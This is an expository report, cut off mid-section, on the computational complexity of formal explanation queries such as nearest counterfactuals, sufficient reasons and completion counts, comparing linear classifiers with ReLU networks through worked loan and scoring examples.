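# The computational complexity of explaining linear and ReLU neural classifiers

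## What is an explanation query, and how is its cost measured?

A classifier is a program that sorts inputs into classes. A bank's classifier, for example, might sort loan applications into "approve" and "reject". Machine learning builds such a program by adjusting numerical weights until the outputs fit past cases, but a rejected applicant can seldom learn the reason for the decision from the weights. Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI) is the field that tries to supply that reason. Many of its methods are heuristics, but a branch called formal XAI accepts only explanations with a mathematical guarantee about the classifier, and these can take a lot of computation. Artelt, Olsen and Tierney (2026), in *On the Hardness of Computing Counterfactual and Semifactual Explanations in XAI*, point out that the computation required may also limit which laws on explanation are feasible.

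The common claim that linear models are more interpretable than deep neural networks is plausible, but it is hard to test without a formal definition of interpretability. *On Formal Counterfactual Explanations* (Ignatiev, Stuckey and Marques-Silva, 2026) still describes interpretability as subjective. *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity* (Barceló, Monet and colleagues, 2020) proposed comparing types of model by how much computation it takes to answer a precisely stated question about a model of each type. The paper calls such a question an explainability query, and this report calls it an explanation query. The type that needs less computation counts as more interpretable with respect to that question. The paper does not claim that this notion captures what people understand.

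### Two families of models

Barceló and colleagues work with yes/no features, so an input is a string $x = (x_1, \dots, x_n)$ of zeros and ones, and a model is a function from such strings to the labels 0 and 1. A linear classifier consists of one weight $w_i$ per feature and a bias $b$. Its output is

$$M(x) = 1 \quad \text{if } w_1x_1 + \dots + w_nx_n + b \ge 0, \qquad M(x) = 0 \quad \text{otherwise.}$$

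In other words, the output is 1 when the weighted sum of the features reaches the threshold $-b$. Much of the literature calls this model a perceptron. As a running example, suppose that a bank uses a linear classifier with five features and a threshold of 5, and that label 1 means "approve". One applicant looks like this:

| Feature | Weight | Applicant's value |
|---|---|---|
| Steady job | 4 | 0 (no) |
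| Income above a set level | 3 | 1 (yes) |
| Savings | 2 | 0 (no) |
| Guarantor | 2 | 0 (no) |
| Missed payment in the past year | −3 | 1 (yes) |

The weighted sum is 3 − 3 = 0, which is below 5, so the classifier rejects the application.

A ReLU network places layers of intermediate units between the features and the output. Each unit computes a weighted sum of the previous layer, adds a bias, and replaces a negative result with zero. This last operation is the rectified linear unit, $\text{relu}(z) = \max(0, z)$. With weight matrices $W^{(i)}$, bias vectors $b^{(i)}$ and $L$ layers in all, the computation starts from $h^{(0)} = x$ and runs

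$$h^{(i)} = \text{relu}\big(h^{(i-1)}W^{(i)} + b^{(i)}\big) \quad \text{for } i = 1, \dots, L-1,$$

$$M(x) = 1 \quad \text{if } h^{(L-1)}W^{(L)} + b^{(L)} \ge 0, \qquad M(x) = 0 \quad \text{otherwise.}$$

Researchers often call this model a multilayer perceptron (MLP). Engineers usually train such classifiers with a smooth output function, the sigmoid, but a trained network's decision depends only on which side of a threshold the final sum falls, so a hard threshold gives the same decisions.

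A very small network already does something that no linear classifier can do. Take two features and the rule

$$M(x) = 1 \quad \text{if } \text{relu}(x_1 + x_2) - 2\,\text{relu}(x_1 + x_2 - 1) - 1 \ge 0.$$

The output is 1 when exactly one of the two features is 1. No linear classifier can compute this, because it would need $w_1 + b \ge 0$, $w_2 + b \ge 0$, $b < 0$ and $w_1 + w_2 + b < 0$. Adding the first two conditions gives $w_1 + w_2 + b \ge -b > 0$, which contradicts the last. In the network, switching $x_1$ from 0 to 1 raises or lowers the output depending on $x_2$, whereas in a linear classifier it always adds the same amount to the sum.

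When $L = 1$, the network has no hidden layers and is a linear classifier. Linear classifiers are therefore a special case of ReLU networks, so no query can be harder for linear classifiers than for ReLU networks in general. The remaining question is whether queries are harder for ReLU networks, and by how much.

### Four questions about one rejection

The applicant's most practical question is what would have to change. A *nearest counterfactual* is an input with the other label that differs from the given one in as few features as possible. In the example, the sum has to rise from 0 to 5. No single change is enough, because the largest gain, from a steady job, is 4. A steady job and savings together bring the sum to 6, so the nearest counterfactual is at distance 2. It is not unique, because a clean payment record and a guarantor together would also be enough.

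One can also ask which facts determined the decision. A *sufficient reason* is a set of features whose current values fix the decision whatever values the other features take. The facts "no steady job" and "missed payment" together are a sufficient reason for the rejection, because even if all the other features were as favourable as possible, the sum would be 3 + 2 + 2 − 3 = 4, which is below the threshold. The missed payment alone is not a sufficient reason, because an applicant with a missed payment and everything else in order reaches 8 and gets the loan.

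There are two queries about sufficient reasons. *Checking a sufficient reason* means deciding whether a given set of features fixes the decision. Finding a *minimum sufficient reason* means finding a set that fixes the decision with as few features as possible. Without the size requirement, the search would be pointless, because the full application is always a sufficient reason for its own label.

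Finally, one can fix some features and count how many settings of the others lead to approval. A *completion* is a full application that agrees with the fixed values, and the *completion count* is the number of completions with label 1. If only the missed payment is fixed, the other four features allow 16 completions, and the classifier approves 4 of them. The proportion, 1/4, is the probability of approval for an applicant with a missed payment if each of the other features is an independent coin toss. If "no steady job" is fixed as well, the classifier approves none of the 8 completions. The count is zero exactly when the fixed values are a sufficient reason for rejection, so a method for counting completions can also check sufficient reasons.

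### Minimal and minimum

A sufficient reason is *minimal* if removing any one feature makes it insufficient. It is *minimum* if no other sufficient reason has fewer features. In the loan example, the set {no steady job, missed payment} is minimum. The set {missed payment, no savings, no guarantor} is also sufficient, because even a steady job and a good income bring the sum only to 4 + 3 − 3 = 4. Dropping any one of its three features makes approval possible, so it is minimal, but it is not minimum because the first set has only two. In *Unifying Formal Explanations*, Bassan, Huang and Katz (2026) use the clumsier but less easily misread terms subset-minimal and cardinally minimal.

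A minimal sufficient reason can be arbitrarily larger than the smallest one. *ExplAIner* (Arenas, Barceló and colleagues, 2026) uses a model that outputs 1 when the first $n$ features are all 1 or the last $p$ features are all 1. The all-ones input has exactly two minimal sufficient reasons, the first block and the last block. With $n = 2$ and $p = 100$, a search that stops at the first minimal set it finds may return 100 features when two would suffice.

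The change-based and the reason-based questions are closely related. A *contrastive reason* is a set of features that can be changed so as to reverse the decision, and a smallest contrastive reason marks the features in which a nearest counterfactual differs from the input. Bassan, Amir and Katz (2024), in *Local vs. Global Interpretability*, note that a set of features is sufficient exactly when the set of all remaining features is not contrastive. Ignatiev and colleagues describe a tighter link: each minimal sufficient reason is a minimal set that shares at least one feature with every minimal contrastive reason, and the same holds with the roles exchanged. In the loan example the minimal contrastive reasons are five pairs:

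- job and payment record;
- job and savings;
- job and guarantor;
- payment record and savings;
- payment record and guarantor.

The job and the payment record are the only pair of features that together touch all five, which again shows that they form the only minimum sufficient reason.

Terminology varies across the literature. Ignatiev and colleagues call a minimal sufficient reason an "abductive explanation" and one that need not be minimal a "weak abductive explanation". They list "prime implicant explanation" and "sufficient reason" as other names for the minimal kind. In this report, as in the work of Barceló and colleagues, a sufficient reason need not be minimal.

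### Why a bound $k$ appears

Finding the nearest counterfactual is an optimisation problem, while most of complexity theory deals with yes/no problems. The standard remedy is to add a number $k$ to the input and ask whether a solution of size at most $k$ exists. Little is lost by this. Anyone who can find the smallest change can answer the yes/no question by comparing its size with $k$, so if the yes/no question is hard, the optimisation is at least as hard. In the other direction, asking the question for $k = 0, 1, 2, \dots, n$ reveals the size of the smallest change after at most $n + 1$ answers. Where Barceló and colleagues give a fast algorithm for the yes/no version, the same algorithm can also output the change itself. The queries then read as follows, with $S$ a set of features:

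- **Nearest counterfactual.** Given $M$, $x$ and $k$: is there an input $y$ that differs from $x$ in at most $k$ features and has $M(y) \ne M(x)$?
- **Checking a sufficient reason.** Given $M$, $x$ and $S$: does every input that agrees with $x$ on $S$ have the label $M(x)$?
- **Minimum sufficient reason.** Given $M$, $x$ and $k$: is there a sufficient reason for $M(x)$ with at most $k$ features?
- **Completion count.** Given $M$ and values for some of the features: how many completions have label 1?

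The question stays the same in each case, while the model and the application vary. Cost means how fast the running time grows with the length of the input, counting every digit of every weight.

### The complexity classes, query by query

The class **P** contains the yes/no problems that some algorithm solves in polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps is bounded by a fixed power of the input length. Theorists treat such problems as efficiently solvable. The nearest-counterfactual problem for linear classifiers is in P.

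For a ReLU network, the same query belongs to **NP**, the class of problems for which every yes answer has a short proof, called a certificate, that a polynomial-time program can verify. Suppose someone claims that changing ten of an application's 100 features would reverse its rejection. The altered application is the certificate, and running the network on it once is enough to check the claim. The definition of NP does not specify how to find a certificate. There are about 17 trillion ways to choose ten features out of 100, so trying them all is impractical.

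**coNP** is the counterpart of NP in which "no" answers have short proofs. An example is checking whether a set of features is a sufficient reason for a ReLU network's decision. If the set is not sufficient, one completion with the other label proves it. If the set is sufficient, there may be no short proof. With 60 features left free, more than a billion billion completions must all have the same label.

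The minimum sufficient reason combines the two difficulties. The answer is yes if

$$\text{there is a set } S \text{ of at most } k \text{ features such that, for every completion } z \text{ of } x \text{ on } S, \; M(z) = M(x).$$

One can guess the set, as in NP, but verifying the guess now means checking it against all completions, which is itself a coNP problem. Problems of this "there is … such that for every …" form make up the class **Σ₂ᵖ** (read "sigma-two-p"). Barceló and colleagues define it as the class of problems that NP could handle with access to an oracle, an imaginary device that answers any NP question in one step. P lies inside NP, and NP lies inside Σ₂ᵖ. Nearly all specialists believe both inclusions are strict, but nobody has proved either.

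Completion counting has a number as its answer, not a yes or no, so its complexity is measured with a counting class. **#P** ("sharp-P") is the class of problems that involve counting the certificates of an NP problem instead of deciding whether one exists. For example, deciding whether any applicant with a missed payment gets the loan is an NP problem, and counting how many do is the corresponding #P problem. Barceló and colleagues place #P above Σ₂ᵖ in difficulty. They add that the comparison requires care because #P contains counting problems and Σ₂ᵖ contains yes/no problems, and that a related yes/no class called PP can be used to address this difference.

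### Hardness, and what it does not mean

Membership in a class sets an upper limit on a problem's difficulty. To set a lower limit, theorists use *reductions*. Problem A reduces to problem B if a polynomial-time program can translate any instance of A into an instance of B, so that a solver for B also solves A. A problem is *hard* for a class if every problem in the class reduces to it, and *complete* if it is also in the class. The nearest counterfactual query for ReLU networks is NP-complete, so a polynomial-time algorithm for it would yield one for every problem in NP, and P would equal NP.

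Such results concern the worst case. If P ≠ NP, no algorithm is both fast and correct on every network and every input, but an algorithm could still be fast on most of the networks people train. Barceló and colleagues list this focus on the worst case among the limitations of their work.

NP-completeness also does not mean that a problem requires exponential time, although popular accounts often say it does. The exponential time hypothesis, long a standard assumption, held that this was true of 3-SAT, the NP-complete problem of deciding whether a certain kind of logical formula can be made true. The hypothesis was refuted in October 2026. *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), a post by the theorist Lance Fortnow on the blog Computational Complexity, describes an OpenAI algorithm whose running time grows more slowly than $2^{cn}$ for every constant $c > 0$, where $n$ is the number of variables.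 *A $2^{o(n)}$ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (Anthropic, 2026) independently reached the same conclusion, and both algorithms also count the solutions.

This has limited consequences for explanation queries. The running times are still far from polynomial, so the results don't affect the working assumption that P ≠ NP. Fortnow also stresses that the speed-up does not carry over to NP problems in general, because translating them into 3-SAT can add too many variables. A query about a ReLU network would face the same obstacle. Szeider calculated in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that OpenAI's algorithm amounts to exhaustive search on any input with fewer than $2^{131071}$ variables and clauses, which covers every input that could fit in a computer's memory.

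### "More interpretable in terms of complexity"

With these notions the 2020 definition takes one sentence. Let $Q$ be an explanation query and let $C_1$ and $C_2$ be two classes of models. Then $C_1$ is *strictly more interpretable in terms of complexity* than $C_2$ with respect to $Q$ if there are complexity classes $K_1 \subsetneq K_2$ such that

$$Q \text{ restricted to } C_1 \text{ is in } K_1, \quad \text{and} \quad Q \text{ restricted to } C_2 \text{ is hard for } K_2.$$

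Here $K_1 \subsetneq K_2$ means that every problem in $K_1$ is also in $K_2$, but the complete problems of $K_2$ are not in $K_1$. For example, $K_1$ may be P and $K_2$ may be NP.

This definition compares families of models, not single trained networks, because running time "as the input grows" has no meaning for one fixed network. It also depends on unproved assumptions such as P ≠ NP, without which no strict inclusion is available. Most importantly, every ranking is relative to a query. The order of two families can reverse when the query changes, and the definition offers no way to combine these rankings into an overall score. Barceló and colleagues acknowledge this and leave a query-independent notion to future work.

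For linear classifiers and ReLU networks they obtained the following results. (They also studied decision trees, whose position relative to linear classifiers varies with the query.)

| Query | Linear classifier | ReLU network |
|---|---|---|
| Nearest counterfactual | in P | NP-complete |
| Checking a sufficient reason | in P | coNP-complete |
| Minimum sufficient reason | in P | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
| Completion count | #P-complete | #P-complete |

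The folklore claim that linear classifiers are strictly more interpretable than ReLU networks is correct in this sense for the first three queries, provided that P ≠ NP. If P = NP, those queries would also be in P for ReLU networks, and this measure would no longer rank linear classifiers as more interpretable.

The gap is widest for the minimum sufficient reason. The difference between NP and Σ₂ᵖ matters in practice because programs called SAT solvers can often solve NP problems of moderate size. Arenas and colleagues therefore consider a polynomial number of calls to such a solver acceptable for computing an explanation. In principle, one call is enough for the nearest counterfactual of a ReLU network. For the minimum sufficient reason, no polynomial number of calls is enough unless Σ₂ᵖ is easier than specialists believe.

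The completion count, however, is #P-complete for both linear and ReLU classifiers, so the definition does not rank one above the other. A bank that wanted the exact proportion of approvals among applicants with a missed payment would have to solve a #P-complete problem even with a linear classifier.

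## How are counterfactuals and sufficient reasons computed for a linear classifier?

With five features, as in the loan example, one can find the smallest change or the smallest reason by trying every set of features. With 100 features there are about $10^{30}$ sets. This search is unnecessary for a linear classifier, because flipping a feature moves the weighted sum by the same amount whatever values the other features have. Instead, one can compute that amount once per feature and sort the results. Barceló and colleagues published this method for yes/no features in 2020. *Explaining Naive Bayes and Other Linear Classifiers with Polynomial Time and Delay* (Marques-Silva, Gerspacher and colleagues, 2020) gave it for a wider family that also allows features with several categories.

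### Margin and scores

A linear classifier with weights (5, 4, −3, 2, 1, −1) and threshold 5 gives the input (1, 1, 0, 1, 0, 1) the label 1, because the weighted sum, 5 + 4 + 2 − 1 = 10, exceeds the threshold. The *margin* $m$ is the distance between the sum and the threshold, here 10 − 5 = 5.

The *score* of a feature is the amount by which flipping it moves the sum towards the other label. The label here is 1, so the score is the amount by which the sum falls. Flipping feature 1 from 1 to 0 lowers the sum by 5, so its score is 5. Flipping feature 3 from 0 to 1 adds its weight of −3, so its score is 3. Flipping feature 6 from 1 to 0 removes its weight of −1, which raises the sum by 1, so its score is −1.

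| Feature | Weight | Value | Sum after flipping it | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 1 | 5 | 5 |
| 2 | 4 | 1 | 6 | 4 |
| 3 | −3 | 0 | 7 | 3 |
| 4 | 2 | 1 | 8 | 2 |
| 5 | 1 | 0 | 11 | −1 |
| 6 | −1 | 1 | 11 | −1 |

Subercaseaux, Arenas and Meel (2025), in *Probabilistic Explanations for Linear Models*, give one formula that covers both labels:

$$s_i = w_i\,(2x_i - 1)\,(2M(x) - 1).$$

Each bracket is either +1 or −1. The first accounts for the direction of the flip and the second for the label. The table already lists the features in decreasing order of score, but in general the algorithm has to sort them.

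### The nearest counterfactual

Flipping features in decreasing order of score until their total score exceeds the margin gives the nearest counterfactual. In the example, flipping feature 1 gives a total of 5, which puts the sum exactly on the threshold, so the label is still 1. Flipping feature 2 as well raises the total to 9 and lowers the sum to 1, which changes the label. The nearest counterfactual is therefore (0, 0, 0, 1, 0, 1), at distance 2.

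The proof that no smaller change exists is an *exchange argument*. Flipping a set $C$ of features lowers the sum by exactly the total of their scores, so $C$ reverses the decision if and only if

$$\sum_{i \in C} s_i > m.$$

Suppose some set $C$ of $k$ features reverses the decision but is not the first $k$ features in the sorted order. Then $C$ contains a feature $j$ outside the first $k$ and lacks a feature $i$ among them, with $s_i \ge s_j$. Replacing $j$ with $i$ does not lower the total, so the new set still reverses the decision. After at most $k$ such exchanges, the set consists of the first $k$ features, so flipping those is also enough. The algorithm therefore finds a smallest solution.

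If all the positive scores together do not exceed the margin, no counterfactual exists, and the classifier gives every possible input the label 1.

### The minimum sufficient reason

A sufficient reason has to survive the worst completion. Suppose one fixes the features in a set $S$ and leaves the others free. The completion most damaging to the decision flips every free feature with a positive score and leaves the other free features alone, since flipping those could not lower the sum. The set $S$ is therefore sufficient if and only if

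$$\sum_{i \notin S,\; s_i > 0} s_i \le m.$$

With this condition, one pass over the features is enough to check whether a set of fixed features is a sufficient reason. Barceló and colleagues use an equivalent check. They add up the contribution of the fixed features, then find the lowest and highest sums that the free features can produce. If features 1 and 2 are fixed in the example, they contribute 9, and the other four contribute between −4 and 3. Every completion therefore has a sum between 5 and 12, so {1, 2} is sufficient. If features 1 and 3 are fixed instead, the sums range from 4 to 12 and fall on both sides of the threshold, so {1, 3} is not sufficient.

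A minimum sufficient reason can be found by keeping features in descending order of score until the positive scores of the remaining features total no more than the margin. The positive scores total 14. Keeping feature 1 leaves 9, which exceeds the margin of 5. Keeping feature 2 as well leaves 3 + 2 = 5, which equals the margin, so {1, 2} is a minimum sufficient reason.

The proof is again an exchange argument. If a sufficient reason contains $j$ but not $i$, and $s_i \ge s_j$, then replacing $j$ with $i$ cannot increase the total of the free features' positive scores. The new set is therefore still sufficient, and it has the same size. Repeating this swap turns any sufficient reason of size $k$ into the first $k$ features of the sorted order.

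A common general-purpose method starts from the full input and frees features one at a time, taking a feature back whenever the set stops being sufficient. The result is always minimal but may not be minimum, depending on the order in which the method tries the features. If it tries the features of the example in the order 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, freeing feature 1 uses up the whole margin of 5. It then has to keep features 2, 3 and 4, so it ends with three features instead of two. If it tries the lowest scores first, it frees 6, 5, 4 and 3 and ends with {1, 2}.

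### How the two answers relate

Let $A_k$ be the total of the $k$ highest positive scores and $P$ the total of all positive scores. For label 1, the two algorithms look for

$$\text{the smallest } k \text{ with } A_k > m \qquad \text{and} \qquad \text{the smallest } k \text{ with } A_k \ge P - m.$$

The first $k$ is the distance to the nearest counterfactual, and the second is the size of a minimum sufficient reason. As the margin between the score and the threshold grows, reversing the decision takes the same number of flips or more, and justifying it takes the same number of features or fewer. In the example, both numbers are 2. If the threshold were 1 instead of 5, the margin would be 9, reversing the decision would take three flips, and feature 1 alone would be a sufficient reason.

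The smallest counterfactual and the minimum sufficient reason can differ greatly in size. Subercaseaux and colleagues describe a classifier with 1,000 features, one of weight 1,000 and the rest of weight 1, with a threshold of 1,250. On the all-ones input, the sum is 1,999 and the margin is 749. Flipping the first feature alone reverses the decision, but a minimum sufficient reason needs 251 features, the first and any 250 of the others, even though fixing only the first preserves the decision in nearly all completions.

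### Label 0

When the label is 0, the sum is below the threshold, and a flip favours label 1 if it raises the sum. The algorithms are the same except in how they handle ties. An input whose sum equals the threshold has label 1, so changing the label from 1 to 0 requires a sum strictly below the threshold, while changing it from 0 to 1 only requires the sum to reach the threshold.

| | Current label 1 | Current label 0 |
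|---|---|---|
| Flipping $C$ reverses the decision if its scores total | more than $m$ | at least $m$ |
| Fixing $S$ settles the decision if the free positive scores total | at most $m$ | less than $m$ |

The rejected loan application has label 0 and a margin of 5. The scores are 4 for the steady job, 3 for the payment record, 2 each for savings and a guarantor, and −3 for income. A clean payment record and a guarantor together score exactly 5, which is enough for approval. If the label were 1 and the numbers were the same, the changes would have to total more than 5 to flip it. Marques-Silva and colleagues give the positive label only to sums strictly above the threshold, so their strict and non-strict inequalities are swapped.

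### Running time, and a naive Bayes example

Sorting accounts for most of the running time of both algorithms. With $n$ features, it takes on the order of $n \log n$ comparisons, which Marques-Silva and colleagues call log-linear time. Barceló and colleagues use a variant of bucket sort, so their running time is proportional to the total number of digits in the model.

Marques-Silva and colleagues also explain why such a fast algorithm was not obvious. They treat finding a minimum sufficient reason as the problem of keeping as few features as possible while their total score reaches a target. This is a form of the knapsack problem, which is NP-hard in general. It is easy here because every feature counts as one, so a feature with a higher score is always a better choice than one with a lower score. If some features counted more than others, this exchange argument would fail.

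The main application is the naive Bayes classifier, which treats features as independent within each class. It multiplies one probability per feature, and taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, so the model is linear in the required sense. For a feature with several categories, the score is the current category's contribution minus the worst category's, so it is never negative.

In the paper's worked example, a classifier predicts whether a listener is young or older from their opinions of four radio stations. One listener likes stations 1 and 3 and dislikes 2 and 4, and the classifier predicts "young" with a margin of 2.56. Stations 1 to 4 score 6.43, 5.90, 0 and 2.49. Station 3 scores 0 because liking it already counts against "young". The scores total 14.82, so the kept scores must add up to more than 14.82 − 2.56 = 12.26. The two largest add up to 12.33, which is just enough.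 Liking station 1 and disliking station 2 is therefore enough for the classifier to predict "young", whatever the listener thinks of the other two.

### Each kind of reason hits the other

The sorted order yields one minimum reason, but an input usually has several minimal ones. In the six-feature example, a set is sufficient if its positive scores total at least 9, and contrastive if they total more than 5. The complete lists of minimal sets are:

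- sufficient reasons: {1, 2}, {1, 3, 4}, {2, 3, 4};
- contrastive reasons: {1, 2}, {1, 3}, {1, 4}, {2, 3}, {2, 4}.

As in the loan example, every set in the first list *hits* every set in the second, meaning that the two share at least one feature. *On Relating 'Why?' and 'Why Not?' Explanations* (Ignatiev, Narodytska and colleagues, 2020) proves this duality for any classifier, deriving it from Raymond Reiter's 1987 theorem about diagnosing faults in systems.

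A direct proof needs only the fact that a set $S$ is sufficient exactly when the features outside it are not contrastive. This means $S$ is sufficient exactly when no contrastive reason lies entirely outside it, so $S$ must share a feature with every contrastive reason. The same argument shows that a set is contrastive exactly when it shares a feature with every sufficient reason.

This makes it possible to compute one list from the other. In the example, one can draw features 1 to 4 as points and the five contrastive pairs as lines joining every two points except 3 and 4. A sufficient reason must include at least one end of every line. If it leaves out 1, it must contain 2, 3 and 4, and if it leaves out 2, it must contain 1, 3 and 4. If it contains both 1 and 2, it already includes an end of every line. The minimal sufficient reasons are therefore {2, 3, 4}, {1, 3, 4} and {1, 2}.

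The duality also shows which features matter. A feature occurs in some minimal sufficient reason exactly when it occurs in some minimal contrastive reason (*Logic-Based Explainability in Machine Learning*, 2022). Features 5 and 6 occur in neither list because both already have the value least favourable to the decision. A feature that can reverse the decision on its own, such as the feature of weight 1,000 above, must be in every sufficient reason.

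Ignatiev and colleagues used single-feature contrastive reasons to examine a nonlinear model, an ensemble of 100 decision trees that distinguished genuine handwritten digits from computer-generated fakes. For many pixels at the edge of the image, changing that single pixel could reverse the model's decision. The generator tended to leave a few grey pixels there, which genuine digits seldom have, and the model relied on this defect.

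For a general classifier, finding a minimum sufficient reason through the duality takes a lot of computation, because it requires listing every contrastive reason and then finding a smallest set that hits all of them. *Formally Explaining Neural Networks within Reactive Systems* (2023) notes that the second step is NP-hard, although modern solvers can often do it and this method can still be faster than a direct search. A linear classifier needs neither step, because the sorted scores give a minimum sufficient reason directly.

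### Listing all minimal reasons

Someone who wants to know which features recur across reasons, or to choose the most understandable reason, needs the whole list. Marques-Silva and colleagues produce it with a search that goes through the features in decreasing order of score and decides for each whether to keep or free it. Two rules keep the search short:

- When the kept scores reach the target, the search outputs the kept set and goes no further down that branch.
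- When the kept scores could not reach the target even with all the remaining features, the search abandons the branch.

In the six-feature example, the target is 9. Keeping features 1 and 2 reaches it, which gives {1, 2}. If the search keeps feature 1 and frees feature 2, it must also keep 3 and 4, which gives {1, 3, 4}. If it frees feature 1, the remaining positive scores total exactly 9, so it must keep features 2, 3 and 4, which gives {2, 3, 4}. The search finds no other sets.

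Every set the search outputs is minimal. The last feature it kept has the lowest score in the set, and the total was below the target without it. Removing any other feature would lower the total by at least as much. This reasoning depends on the sorting. A search through the features in increasing order could keep 4, free 3, and then keep 2 and 1. It would output {1, 2, 4}, which is not minimal because feature 4 is unnecessary.

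The second rule ensures that every branch the search enters leads to at least one reason, so the time between outputs is at most proportional to the number of features. Marques-Silva and colleagues call this, together with the initial sorting, log-linear delay. It is a form of *polynomial delay*, which means that the time to produce each new item has a polynomial bound, however long the whole list is. With "more than 5" as the target, the same search lists the minimal contrastive reasons.

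The minimal sufficient reasons of a linear classifier can be listed with polynomial delay, but this does not seem to hold even for closely related models. A classifier is monotonic if raising the value of a feature never lowers the output. A linear classifier over yes/no features becomes monotonic once we swap 0 and 1 for every feature with a negative weight. *On Efficiently Explaining Graph-Based Classifiers* (2021) notes that for monotonic functions in general, one minimal reason is still easy to find, but there is evidence that they cannot all be listed with polynomial delay. *Explanations for Monotonic Classifiers* (2021) shows that for a monotonic classifier with $N$ features, it is NP-complete to decide whether there are at least $\lfloor N/2 \rfloor + 1$ minimal sufficient reasons. An algorithm with polynomial delay could decide this in polynomial time by running until it had either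 output that many reasons or stopped.

### Why the list can be exponentially long

A short wait for each item does not make the list short. Consider a classifier with $n$ features, all of weight 1, where $n$ is even and the threshold is $n/2$. On the all-ones input every feature has score 1, and a set is sufficient exactly when it contains at least half of the features. Every set of exactly $n/2$ features is therefore a minimal sufficient reason, and the number of these sets is

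$$\binom{n}{n/2} \approx \frac{2^n}{\sqrt{\pi n/2}}.$$

This count, $\binom{n}{n/2}$, is 184,756 for 20 features and about $10^{29}$ for 100. No classifier of any kind can have more minimal sufficient reasons for one input, because none of these reasons can contain another. By Sperner's theorem, a family of subsets of $n$ features with that property has at most $\binom{n}{n/2}$ members.

A linear classifier with unequal weights can still have a huge number of minimal sufficient reasons. In the 1,000-feature example of Subercaseaux and colleagues, each minimal sufficient reason consists of one fixed feature and any 250 of the other 999, which gives more than $10^{242}$ of them. They all have the same size, so listing only the minimum ones would not shorten the list.

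### How the algorithm performed

Marques-Silva and colleagues trained naive Bayes classifiers on 37 public datasets and had their program list up to a million minimal sufficient reasons for each of 94,174 inputs. The number of reasons per input ranged from one to at least a million, with an average of about 29,200. The program took 0.23 seconds per input on average and at most 12 seconds. A single reason took at most a few tens of microseconds. At a million reasons every 12 seconds, listing every reason for the 100-feature example above would take nearly 40 million billion years.

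The earlier exact method, STEP, compiles the classifier into a decision diagram, a graph that represents its decision on every possible input, and then extracts the reasons from the diagram. The diagram can be exponentially large. Within limits of two hours and 32 gigabytes of memory, STEP compiled only 9 of the 37 classifiers. It ran out of memory on 19 and out of time on 9. The successful compilations took between 1 and 4,300 seconds. Even excluding this time, STEP took 4 to 20 times as long as the new program to list the reasons.

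The comparison favours the new program in two ways. STEP accepts only yes/no features, so the researchers had to make each category a separate feature and retrain the classifiers, a solution they call "not ideal". STEP also handles Bayesian network classifiers in general, even those whose features depend on one another, while the sorting method works only because naive Bayes adds up a separate contribution from each feature. The experiment therefore mainly measures the benefit of using this additive structure.

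The researchers also used the complete lists to check two popular heuristic tools, Anchor and SHAP. Anchor uses sampling to look for a set of features that almost always fixes the decision, and SHAP assigns each feature a numerical importance. On two of the datasets, the researchers compared the features these tools selected with those that occurred most often in the exact reasons. The overlap was usually large, but in more than 2,000 cases Anchor's explanation contained none of the most frequent features. The tools were also no faster than the exact method, with Anchor taking 1.55 seconds per explanation and SHAP almost 100. However, frequency in the list is only one possible measure of importance, and a rare reason can be as correct as a common one.

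### What sorting depends on

The exchange argument requires only that the features' contributions add up and that no contribution depends on another feature, so it still works when a contribution is not a weight times a value. *Provably Explaining Neural Additive Models* (Bassan, Elboher and colleagues, 2026) extends the method to neural additive models, which pass each feature through its own small neural network and add the outputs. A feature's score is the gap between its current output and the worst output within a permitted range. Computing that gap exactly can be hard, so the algorithm estimates each gap only precisely enough to rank the features.

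On a breast cancer dataset, the sorting method took 36 seconds and found minimum reasons averaging 4.0 features. Freeing features one by one, in the order of the dataset, took 635 seconds and kept 16.6 features on average. On a credit dataset, the sorting method was slower, at 318 seconds against 146, but its reasons averaged 5.6 features instead of 15.6.

Sorting doesn't work when features interact. In the small ReLU network that outputs 1 when exactly one of two features is 1, the effect of flipping one feature depends on the other, so there are no fixed scores to sort. In *Do Feature Interactions Break Explainability?*, Refaeli, Elboher and colleagues (2026) proved that finding a minimum sufficient reason is Σ₂ᵖ-hard for additive models whose terms may each depend on several features, even if the number of features per term is at most some fixed constant. The problem is also Σ₂ᵖ-hard for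 ReLU networks in general.

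## Why is the nearest counterfactual hard to find in a ReLU network?

Sorting works for a linear classifier because flipping a feature changes the sum by a fixed amount. In a ReLU network, the effect of a flip can depend on the other features in almost any way, since ReLU units can simulate any logical circuit. Barceló and colleagues use this to build networks whose nearest counterfactual gives the solution to a known hard problem.

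### Logic gates from ReLU units

A logical circuit consists of gates wired together without loops. Each gate takes values that are 0 or 1 and computes NOT, AND or OR. A single ReLU unit can replace a NOT gate or an AND gate, and two units in a row can replace an OR gate:

$$\text{NOT } x = \text{relu}(1 - x)$$

$$x_1 \text{ AND} \dots \text{AND } x_n = \text{relu}\big(x_1 + \dots + x_n - (n-1)\big)$$

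$$x_1 \text{ OR} \dots \text{OR } x_n = \text{relu}\big(1 - \text{relu}(1 - x_1 - \dots - x_n)\big)$$

In the AND unit, the expression inside the brackets equals 1 if all $n$ inputs are 1 and is at most 0 otherwise. In the OR formula, the inner unit outputs 1 only if every input is 0, and the outer unit negates that output. Every output is again 0 or 1, so one unit's output can be another's input, as with logic gates.

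One mismatch remains. A wire in a circuit can skip levels, but each layer of a network reads only the layer before it. Barceló and colleagues solve this with units that compute $\text{relu}(z)$, which leaves 0 and 1 unchanged and so carries a value forward by one layer. For example, "($x_1$ OR $x_2$) AND NOT $x_3$" becomes

$$\begin{aligned}
\text{layer 1:} \quad & a = \text{relu}(1 - x_1 - x_2), \quad b = \text{relu}(1 - x_3) \\
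\text{layer 2:} \quad & c = \text{relu}(1 - a), \quad b' = \text{relu}(b) \\
\text{layer 3:} \quad & d = \text{relu}(c + b' - 1) \\
\text{output:} \quad & 1 \text{ if } 2d - 1 \ge 0.
\end{aligned}$$

The unit $b'$ only carries the value of $b$ forward while the other units finish computing the OR. Connections that the circuit lacks get weight 0. The number of carrying units is at most the number of wires times the number of levels, so a program can translate any circuit into an equivalent network in polynomial time.

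### The reduction from Vertex Cover

A graph consists of points, called vertices, and lines between pairs of them, called edges. A *vertex cover* is a set of vertices that includes at least one end of every edge. Vertex Cover, the problem of deciding whether a graph has a vertex cover with at most $k$ vertices, is NP-complete.

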